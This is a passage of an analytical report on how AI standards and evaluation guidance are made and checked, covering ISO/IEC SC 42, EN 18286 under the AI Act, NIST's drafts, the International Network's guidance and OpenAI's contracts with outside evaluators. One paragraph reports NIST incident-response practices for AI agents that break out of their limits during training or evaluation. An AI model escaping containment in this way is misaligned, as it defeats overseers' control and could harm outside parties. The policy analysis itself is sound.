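The composition of a committee matters more in a negotiation than in an experiment. SC 42's 2020 plan listed 31 participating and 16 observing countries. About 150 people attended its meetings in person, and more than 220 attended online. Many countries were interested, but a delegate from any of them could work for a technology company, a university or a government. In 2019 the committee had said it wanted to involve consumers and academic researchers more. By its own assessment a year later, outreach had made its experts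 and partner organisations more diverse, but this doesn't show how much influence the newcomers had. Industry's influence is also disputed in Europe, where standards bodies are writing standards for the AI Act.

Organisations that speak for workers and consumers can join as liaisons. By 2020, SC 42 had approved the European Trade Union Confederation, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, among others. Liaisons can attend meetings and appoint experts to working groups, and the committee must treat their comments like those of a national body, but they cannot vote. If the committee rejects a comment from Consumers International, the organisation has to persuade national bodies to vote against the draft. IEEE's balance rule addresses this problem more directly because it applies to the people who vote, but it depends on enough consumers and academics signing up and on everyone declaring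 the right category.

A country that loses the argument can appeal within eight weeks, first to the parent committee and then up to the boards of ISO or IEC. It can argue that the committee broke the rules or that a decision is bad for safety, health, the environment or trade, so an appeal could in principle address a technical mistake. However, an appeal about a vote or draft must involve a question of principle or a text that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot. Only national bodies can appeal, so an individual expert who thinks a requirement is dangerous needs her country's support.

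The last remedy is revision. From May 2027, under the new Directives, every standard will have a stability date, by which the committee must decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw it. For a first edition, the date can be at most five years after publication, which for 42001 would mean the end of 2028. National bodies have to gather outside feedback before the review, and the committee should consider whether the text has become outdated. The committee can start a revision earlier if it sees a need. It can also confirm the standard unchanged for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes.

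## European standards for the AI Act: a vote, then an assessment by the Commission

Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no such advantage under EU law. Because a harmonised standard can create this presumption, it has to pass two checks. National standards bodies vote on it, much as they do at ISO and IEC, and the Commission then assesses whether it delivers what the law requires.

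The AI Act uses harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice. The Act sets out the duties in general terms, for example that people must be able to oversee the system, and the standards supply the detail.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write these standards. They consist of 34 national standards bodies, according to Euronews (2025). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, before the Act was law, and sent an amended request in 2025. The first resulting standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which was called prEN 18286 as a draft.

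### Why companies could not simply use ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its product. In the draft of EN 18286, listed in CEN's catalogue record *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality means compliance with every requirement of the Act that applies to providers. The draft has clauses on data, suppliers, changes to a system after release and reporting serious incidents.

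The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, which covers similar ground, would be enough for Article 17, and concluded that it would not. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had found "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. Adam Leon Smith described another obstacle in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the draft. He wrote that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the provider choose from a list of controls.

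The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable even though national bodies had approved it in a ballot. These results are compatible because the national bodies were deciding whether the text was acceptable as an international standard, while the Commission was deciding whether it fitted one article of the AI Act.

### The enquiry on prEN 18286

CEN and CENELEC approved the project in October 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that JTC 21 held internal ballots in June 2025 on two drafts, apparently including this one, and that both drew many comments. National bodies could vote and comment during the public enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. According to Leon Smith, 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the consumer association ANEC.

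The Commission describes the enquiry as open to any stakeholder, but outsiders first had to obtain the draft. In Germany, the national body DIN offered a German and English edition from €149.80. DIN's entry for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a publication date of 20 February 2026, four weeks after the European enquiry closed, and a comment deadline of 20 April. Anyone in Germany who waited for this edition was too late to influence the country's vote in the enquiry, though their comments could still have reached the committee before the final text.

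The draft evidently did well enough to continue, because the catalogue lists 11 June 2026 as the closing date of a vote on formal approval. The record contains no voting figures for either stage and no count of comments, so readers can't tell whether the standard passed easily, or which countries objected and why.

### The October 2025 shortcut

Two weeks before the enquiry opened, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the delayed AI standards. Their Technical Boards, which supervise the committees, had already stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 14–16 October 2025 the boards asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, and that they allowed publication after a positive enquiry without the separate Formal Vote that usually follows.

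| Stage | Usual route | Route without a Formal Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Working group | Small drafting group, then final comments from the working group |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote; stakeholders can comment | The same |
| Comments from the enquiry | Working group resolves them before the final vote | Committee addresses them in the next version |
| Formal Vote | National bodies vote on the final text | None |
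| Commission's assessment | Before citation | The same |

The third row matters more than the fourth. If an engineer notices during the enquiry that two clauses contradict each other, the usual route lets the working group fix them before the national bodies vote on the revised text. On the shortcut, a draft that wins the enquiry vote is published with the contradiction still in it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would deal with the comments in a new version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

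ISO and IEC hold comments over only at their final ballot, whereas under the shortcut the first public round can also be the last.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry stayed open to everyone. The open enquiry preserves the members' power to reject a draft, but it does much less for a commenter who supports the standard and wants one clause fixed. Several of the key people involved opposed the measures, according to the summary of MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

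EN 18286 probably did not take the shortcut, because the catalogue entry for 11 June points to a second vote. The committee may also have revised the draft in the 20 weeks between the enquiry and the approval. The draft's scope covered the "improvement" of a quality management system as well as its definition, implementation and maintenance. The newer catalogue summary omits improvement and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. This is weak evidence of a revision, since a catalogue summary doesn't have to match the standard word for word.

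### The Commission's assessment

The Commission can ask outside experts, called harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultants, to check a standard and advise on whether to cite it. It does this especially when it lacks the expertise itself. For the AI Act it decided to rely on its own staff, in two units of its AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. The staff use the consultants' checklist, whose criteria CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed. It includes these points:

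- The requirements must be coherent with EU law, and the standard should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably.
- The wording must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests must be reproducible, and suitable for showing objectively that a product meets the legal requirements.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

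Under the second point, a Commission official using the checklist should object to a clause that requires monitoring only "at planned intervals", even if every country would accept it in a vote.

The last criterion is odd for EN 18286, because a quality management standard is about the company. The draft has clauses on resources and competence, and it could hardly leave out resources, since Article 17 calls for resource management. The officials must have set this criterion aside or read it loosely. The third criterion, on reproducible tests, also suits a standard for measuring accuracy much better than one for organising a company. For this first standard, the officials therefore probably spent most of the assessment comparing its clauses with the Act. An annex to the draft helps by setting out how the clauses relate to the legal requirements.

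In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist and found real problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The committee received these objections eight months before prEN 18286 went to the enquiry, while it still had time to address them.

Commission officials also follow the drafting. At the time of the Commission's reply, seven were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from one of the two AI Office units with the expertise for the final assessment. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission argues that this catches defects early. When it relied on outside consultants, defects were often found only at the end, which led to rejection or further revision.

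That is a good reason for the arrangement, but it makes the assessment somewhat less independent. A journal would hesitate to send a paper to someone who had spent two years advising its authors. The Commission also had more at stake than an outside consultant would have had, because it was urging CEN and CENELEC to deliver faster and a rejection would have added to the delay.

If the assessment is negative, the Commission doesn't cite the standard. CEN and CENELEC can still publish it, but companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity. The standards bodies can revise the text and offer it again.

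EN 18286 passed, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. They announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its citation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox noted in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the citation was the first for any standard under the AI Act and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

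### Late standards and the new dates for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to have the AI standards ready by August 2025, a year before the first rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. In April 2025 they told Euronews that the work would extend into 2026. They gave some of the reasons in slides presented to the Council of the EU: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts involved were new to writing standards.

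In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law. The result, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explained that the delay was meant to allow time for the standards and other support to be ready.

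The progress of a standards committee thus helped determine when the law would start to protect people. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 will not have the protection she would have had under the original deadline. But if that deadline had stood, companies would have had to follow the rules in August 2026 without any cited standards, and many would have had to guess what an adequate system looked like.

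The new dates also weaken the case for the shortcut. When the Technical Boards adopted it in October 2025, the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than ten months. The committee now has more time to resolve comments before publication, although companies need some of that time to apply the standards.

Providers will also need the other standards, because EN 18286 covers only Article 17. The Commission also requested standards on data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In October 2026, a provider could therefore benefit from the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but had no cited standard for how accurate its system should be or how people should oversee it.

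### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that scrutinises corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that Big Tech firms are overrepresented in JTC 21. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for and wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

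Outsiders struggle to check the claim because no official list of the experts' employers is public. In May 2025 the organisation asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who else took part or whom those people work for. Anyone counting the industry experts therefore has to identify employers by other means, and can easily miss a consultant's clients.

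In its answer, the Commission cited a survey that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, led by ETUC, sent out in March 2025. The survey asked about nationality, gender and the interests that people represented. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. It added that industry's central role is justified because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

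This is useful evidence against the claim that industry has a large majority, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave neither the number of replies nor the share of each group. The "independents" may include self-employed consultants who work for companies, and the complainant wanted these consultants' interests disclosed. The number of people in each group is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for two years, while a university researcher may have to fit the work around her teaching.

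Small Business Standards, an organisation for small businesses, chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, which is some evidence against domination by the largest firms. ANEC had experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards, ANEC, ETUC and an environmental coalition have a recognised role under EU law and receive EU money. Annual grants for all their standards work, not only AI, average €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers that these four organisations can take part in any committee or working group and comment on drafts. Like the liaisons at ISO and IEC, they have no vote.

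### What the Court of Justice decided

The dispute stems from two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction*, from 2016, arose from an Irish case about building materials. The Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. It pointed to the Commission's role in the process, which includes monitoring the standards bodies' work in detail and confirming that final drafts comply before they are cited.

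In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the technical content of the standards, though it could decide whether to endorse them. When the Ombudsman asked how that was consistent with the judgment, the Commission accepted responsibility for the monitoring and the final assessment. It still maintained that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements.

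These positions leave some responsibility unclaimed. If companies followed EN 18286 faithfully and its procedure for reporting incidents still missed most of them, CEN and CENELEC could reply that the Commission had judged the standard sufficient, and the Commission could reply that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the technical content. The Commission's excuse would be weaker, because only its citation of the standard gave the procedure legal effect.

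In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, from March 2024, two organisations that campaign for open access to law and public information had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and the Court ruled against it. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they formed part of EU law. Standards bodies normally sell their texts, so the ruling also affects their income.

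The Commission reads the judgment as applying only once a standard has been cited. It argues that, until then, a standard has no legal effect and disclosing the preparatory papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, people should have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, but they had a weaker claim to see the draft a year earlier, when their comments could have changed it.

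The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considers the question less settled. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, she wrote that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Commission's commercial argument is also stronger for the draft than for these documents, because people could use a free draft instead of buying the standard, whereas a list of participants would not reduce sales.

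On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards, as the Ombudsman's office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She can't force the Commission to comply. When she asked, EN 18286 had been in the Official Journal for six weeks, so any change would mainly benefit later standards.

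### If a cited standard proves inadequate

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A restriction could, for example, leave the presumption of conformity in place for most of the standard but not for a defective clause. Withdrawal would end the presumption without banning the standard.

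This remedy can address an error that both earlier checks missed, but it has two weaknesses. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can't file an objection themselves, so a researcher with evidence of a defect has to persuade a government or the Parliament to act. The Commission also rules on the objection, so it has to reconsider a standard it has already judged good enough.

The Commission has a stronger power under Article 41 of the AI Act. If the standards are late or inadequate, it can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules that companies can follow instead of a harmonised standard. This would avoid a long wait for consensus and make the Commission clearly responsible for the content. But it would lose the national bodies' vote and some of the practical knowledge in JTC 21, where people who build AI systems can point out requirements that won't work.

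In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications, and said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

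## NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and the International Network: comment and internal review

Before a government AI institute publishes guidance or an evaluation report, it may ask the public for comments, consult other institutes and have its own staff check the text. The institute decides for itself which objections to accept. No outside body votes on the document or assesses it the way the Commission assessed EN 18286.

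In the United States, a centre within NIST, the national standards agency, does this work. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

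### NIST AI 800-2 and its commenters

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. In these tests, a language model answers questions or attempts tasks, and software scores the results. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. CAISI drew on its experience of testing models with leading American AI organisations.

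NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a comment period in which anyone could email comments until 31 March. In this notice, CAISI asked which practices were missing, whether any content was incorrect or unclear, and which practices were already established or only emerging. People who run evaluations are well placed to answer the last question from experience.

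The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, published its submission as *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). It asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation, to address evaluations used for certification, and to acknowledge that people without technical training also rely on the results. It argued that benchmark results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. The concern is reasonable, since a test good enough for choosing between two chatbots may be too crude for setting an insurance premium. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, although it mentioned in the notice that buyers of AI systems also read evaluation reports.

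EPIC, an American privacy organisation, also published its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Readers depend on commenters to publish their own letters, because CAISI wrote that it did not plan to publish the feedback, though the emails might be subject to public disclosure. CAISI also did not promise in the notice to answer the comments, whereas ISO and IEC committees record their responses. Without such a record, readers can compare a later version of NIST AI 800-2 with the draft to see what changed, but they cannot see which requests NIST rejected or why.

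Other institutes relied on the initial public draft without waiting for a revised version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed its *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026, more than three months after the comment period closed, and the guidance links to that draft. The draft could still have contained errors that commenters had already reported.

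NIST handles comments differently from one document to the next. For NIST AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful AI models, it published a second public draft and accepted comments through regulations.gov, the US government's website for public consultations, according to NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024). A second draft lets commenters check whether NIST understood their objections to the first while there is still time to raise them again.

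NIST (2026) told commenters on NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, that it might release their comments and that its staff might use AI to help summarise or analyse them. AI could help staff sort hundreds of emails, but a summary gives most space to points that many people raised. A single comment identifying a wrong formula would be more important than fifty requests for clearer wording, so someone at NIST should still read every comment in full.

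The latest consultation, on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened on 24 November 2026 and closes on 22 February 2027. (SI stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now uses for AI in its official communications.) The draft is about measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Commenters have 90 days, compared with 60 for NIST AI 800-2. The extra month is useful because uplift studies involve human participants, so commenters may need to consult experts in experimental design as well as AI engineers.

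NIST also consults selected groups. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits set for them during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that members of a task group in NIST's consortium had provided feedback. The task group specialises in the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, so its members probably found technical problems that most of the public would have missed. But consulting a consortium leaves out people who haven't joined it, such as the owner of a website that an escaped agent might attack.

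### Zero drafts: public comment before a standards committee starts work

NIST announced its zero drafts project in March 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary version of a standard that NIST prepares with public input and then submits to a standards body as a proposal. One of the pilot's two topics was the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines this standard, and NIST invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. NIST planned to write a full text next and invite comments on that too. The draft would then go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed the project and SC 42 accepted it, the usual ISO/IEC process of comments and ballots would follow. NIST expected to have no more influence over the result than any other contributor to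 a national body.

The public therefore gets two chances to comment before the standards committee begins. Both come early enough to change the structure of the standard, whereas the text is nearly finished by the enquiry stage. Anyone could also read the outline for free, unlike the draft of EN 18286. NIST warned that submissions would become part of the public record, so this process should be easier for outsiders to follow than the one for NIST AI 800-2.

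Much of the outline concerns terminology. NIST uses "evaluation" as the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. A customer service chatbot could pass verification by correctly answering every question in its specification but fail validation because real customers ask about other things.

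NIST kept the proposed standard general because it thought the field was changing too fast for detailed technical requirements. It also asked commenters to point out anything that was "not ready for standardization". Someone should ask this before a ballot, because ISO and IEC allow votes on requirements that nobody has tried out.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted such models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of image and gives a narrow range of answers, so developers can fairly easily specify what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and may have dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity that nobody specified in advance. The Forum wanted the appendix to describe the methods companies have developed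 to find such abilities.

This is a sound technical argument, and NIST could accept it without rewriting the main text because the outline already had an appendix for current methods. However, the Forum recommended drawing on its own technical reports, which build on its member firms' expertise, and on similar practices. An international standard might then present the companies' current methods as good practice, including those for third-party assessments of their own models. Comments from independent evaluators could balance this, if enough of them have time to write.

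The Forum also asked NIST to explain marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose that novices complete 30% of a dangerous task with a search engine and 35% with a model. The marginal increase is 5 percentage points. The comparison is fair if both groups had similar skills and equal time. If the search-engine group received unusually good training, the model would look safer than it is. A reviewer would need the details of both groups to judge whether the comparison is fair.

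Even if NIST accepted all these requests, the resulting changes could be removed later. INCITS/AI could change the draft before proposing it, and the United States has one vote in SC 42.

### From consensus areas to the Network's guidance

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed its name to emphasise measurement. In December 2025 its members met researchers and companies in San Diego to discuss good evaluation practice.

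In February 2026 they published the results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. For example, evaluators should define their objectives before testing, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and check the quality of results even when resources are short. The members left five questions open:

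- Should evaluators use risk models, which are theories of how a measured ability could lead to harm in the real world?
- What should they prioritise when money and time are limited?
- What information should they share or withhold?
- How flexible should templates for evaluation reports be?
- How should they test complete AI systems, as opposed to models alone?

The consensus was not independent of NIST's draft. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI called the consensus preliminary and wrote that it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft of NIST AI 800-2. That draft had been public for two weeks, with more than six weeks left for comment. CAISI also promised to keep advocating for American interests in the Network, so the members were negotiating as well as comparing technical experience.

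The Network completed its first guidance document for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI, which coordinated the Network that year, described the document as support for third-party evaluators. In February the members had agreed in general terms to recommend quality assurance, such as analysing transcripts. The July document is more specific and advises evaluators to begin with small trial runs, keep full logs, and read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs.

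An evaluator who followed this advice would probably have found the broken tool in the invented 40-task example, because the same error message appeared in ten failed runs. The guidance mainly covers simpler tests than those for AI agents, but the Network notes that many of the practices it describes also apply to agents.

The document does not cover the interpretation of results, so it does not explain the last step in that example, from a score of 30% to the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift and the construction of new evaluations. The members wanted to start with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first. But governments worried about dangerous abilities will often need the kinds of evaluation that the document omits.

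The guidance still does not settle what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. UK AISI reported that three members had each written about one of the open questions under their own names. The French institute advised evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light testing. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's wrote about what to disclose. Such posts are easier to produce than an agreed text, but the French advice does not necessarily represent the position of all ten members.

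### What agreement among institutes can miss

Agreement among the ten members, like approval in an ISO/IEC ballot, is better evidence that a practice is workable than that it produces accurate results. The Network relied on NIST's draft throughout, so its guidance and NIST AI 800-2 are not independent sources.

Some of the Network's advice has strong support beyond its members' agreement. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and the Network tells them to do this on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Otherwise, they may choose settings that happen to suit the test questions, which would make the score too high. Statisticians have long split their data for the same reason.

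The recommended proportions are more doubtful. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score, plus two to five tasks for initial exploration. In a 40-task test, reserving a quarter for the final score would leave ten tasks. If the model solved three of them, it would score 30%, as in the invented example, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 11% to 60%, compared with 18% to 45% for all 40 tasks. Ten tasks would then be too few to establish whether the model was below the 50% threshold, even if every tool worked. The Network calls the proportions a rule of thumb and leaves room for judgement, but a new evaluator may just copy them.

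The Network also advises evaluators to compare results on the exploratory tasks with scores published by the developer or others. This is meant to detect whether a provider is accidentally serving a degraded model, for example because of a software fault, but the check may be too weak. With only five tasks, a model that normally solves 60% will solve two or fewer about a third of the time by chance, and a model degraded to 40% will solve three or more just as often. The comparison can catch a model that fails at everything, but it will often miss a moderate fault.

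The institutes could test such guidance by planting known faults in several evaluations, giving the guidance to half of the participating teams, and counting how many faults each team finds. The test would take some money and a few weeks of work, and it would give better evidence of whether the guidance helps than another round of agreement would.

### How institutes check their own evaluation reports

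An institute may not follow good guidance in its own reports. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so it can look for abilities that a public user would struggle to reach.

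CAISI added that evaluators from other parts of government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. These experts may know more about weapons or cyberattacks than CAISI's own staff, and they are more independent because they work outside CAISI, although they work for the same government. CAISI did not say in the announcement whether the experts review written reports or only help with the tests, or whether developers read reports before publication.

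The developer's role matters because CAISI needs access to the developer's next model. The agreements are also meant to encourage voluntary product improvements, so CAISI has good reason to tell a company about a vulnerability before the public learns of it. But the company could use the same conversation to press for softer conclusions. Readers can judge this risk better if CAISI states when the company saw the draft and what changed afterwards.

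The Canadian institute's post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes that every evaluator disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer and explain how far people checked any automated scoring. The minimum list does not include who reviewed the report, so an institute could disclose everything on it and still leave readers unsure whether anyone outside the testing team had looked at the logs.

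The Network's guidance describes a potentially powerful internal check it calls preregistration, in which an institute reviews and approves the planned experiments and a draft report before it starts working with the model. In the invented example, the draft would have stated which scores count as below the threshold, so nobody could have moved the threshold after seeing a politically awkward result. Preregistration wouldn't have revealed the broken tool, because that fault appeared only during the test, so someone would still have had to check the logs afterwards.

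Expert review of the test questions is another partial check. Scale AI worked with the American centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale said that experts curated the questions and that evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them, FedScoop reported. Such review helps catch errors in the chemistry. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the answers, which also prevents most outside chemists from looking for errors the reviewers missed.

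The Treasury's Aqua Book, published in 2015, gives British officials more general guidance on checking their work. It covers analysis across government, from spending forecasts to transport models, and appeared after errors in the government's calculations had undermined a competition for a major rail franchise. The book separates the commissioner, who needs the analysis, from the analyst, who produces it, and the assurer, who makes sure the checks were adequate. It also calls for verification, to find errors, and validation, to establish that the analysis suits its purpose. The amount of checking should depend on the stakes. A colleague's review may be enough for a simple calculation, while an important model may need outside peer review or an audit.

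UK AISI is part of a government department, so it is fair to judge its reports by the Aqua Book. In the 40-task example, verification would include reading the failed runs, and validation would include asking whether the tasks resemble what an attacker would do. The Network recommends similar work, but mostly addresses the evaluators who ran the test. The Aqua Book also requires someone else to be satisfied that the evaluators did the work properly. However, that person can work in the same department and may share its interest in a quick or welcome result.

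Under the Aqua Book's approach, a report on whether a model could help to build a weapon should receive some of the most demanding checks, including outside review. But its logs may contain dangerous instructions, so the institute cannot send them to just any expert. The Canadian institute suggests sharing sensitive results securely with trusted organisations, including other members of the Network. One institute could therefore ask another to read its logs and question its conclusions before publication, then name the reviewing institute in the report.

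## OpenAI and METR: reports approved by the company evaluated

Unlike a government institute, a private evaluator often can't decide for itself when its report is ready. It can test an unreleased model only under a contract with the developer, and that contract may give the developer the final decision on publication. OpenAI has published parts of its contracts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, has described how OpenAI used its rights.

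### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI set out its terms in a blog post of 19 November 2025, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to pass on what they learn. In the contract excerpts at the end of the post, OpenAI calls the evaluator the "Supplier" and allows it to use its findings for research and publication on three conditions:

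- The use is not commercial.
- It does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed to this in writing beforehand.
- The evaluator submits the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing anything.

The definition of confidential information covers any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, all of its outputs, and any findings the evaluator made by using it. Each version of a model counts separately, so if an evaluator tests an early version in June and OpenAI launches a later one in July, the June results stay confidential.

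The same applies to versions that OpenAI never releases, such as the "helpful-only" models that answer even harmful requests and so let evaluators look for dangerous abilities. Some of the most important safety results therefore stay confidential permanently under this clause.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without approval. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an evaluator's actual contract may differ from both.

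OpenAI wrote that it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are good reasons to read a report before publication, but the approval clause does not limit OpenAI to them. It does not list acceptable grounds for refusal or set a deadline for OpenAI to answer.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model without safeguards completed 6 of 20 simulated break-ins, describes the model's method, and concludes that the planned safeguards are too weak. Confidentiality might justify cutting the description of the method, and accuracy would justify changing 6 to 5 if the logs showed that the evaluator had miscounted. Neither would justify removing the conclusion, but the published clause would not forbid OpenAI from withholding approval until the evaluator removed it.

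A narrower clause could serve the stated purpose by giving the company two weeks to mark specific secrets for removal and suggest factual corrections, but no right to approve the report. OpenAI might reply that nobody can list every kind of sensitive information in advance, and that a leaked secret can't be taken back. That is a fair argument for letting the company decide what counts as secret, but it doesn't justify letting the company judge whether its own safeguards are adequate.

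The agreement's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator who wanted to complain about a refusal might have needed OpenAI's permission to describe the clause that allowed it. OpenAI made such a complaint easier by publishing the excerpts.

### Payment and free access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. This rule removes the most direct incentive to write a flattering report, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

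METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Evaluation reports*, a list of its published work. In a later version of the page, titled *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR added that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units of text used to measure and bill model use). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Unlike OpenAI, METR evidently does not count free use of models as compensation, so its statement is best read as meaning that it accepts no money for evaluations.

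METR could probably manage without the free tokens. In August 2026 it announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Access to unreleased models would be much harder to replace, because no donor can buy it.

### GPT-5: three redactions

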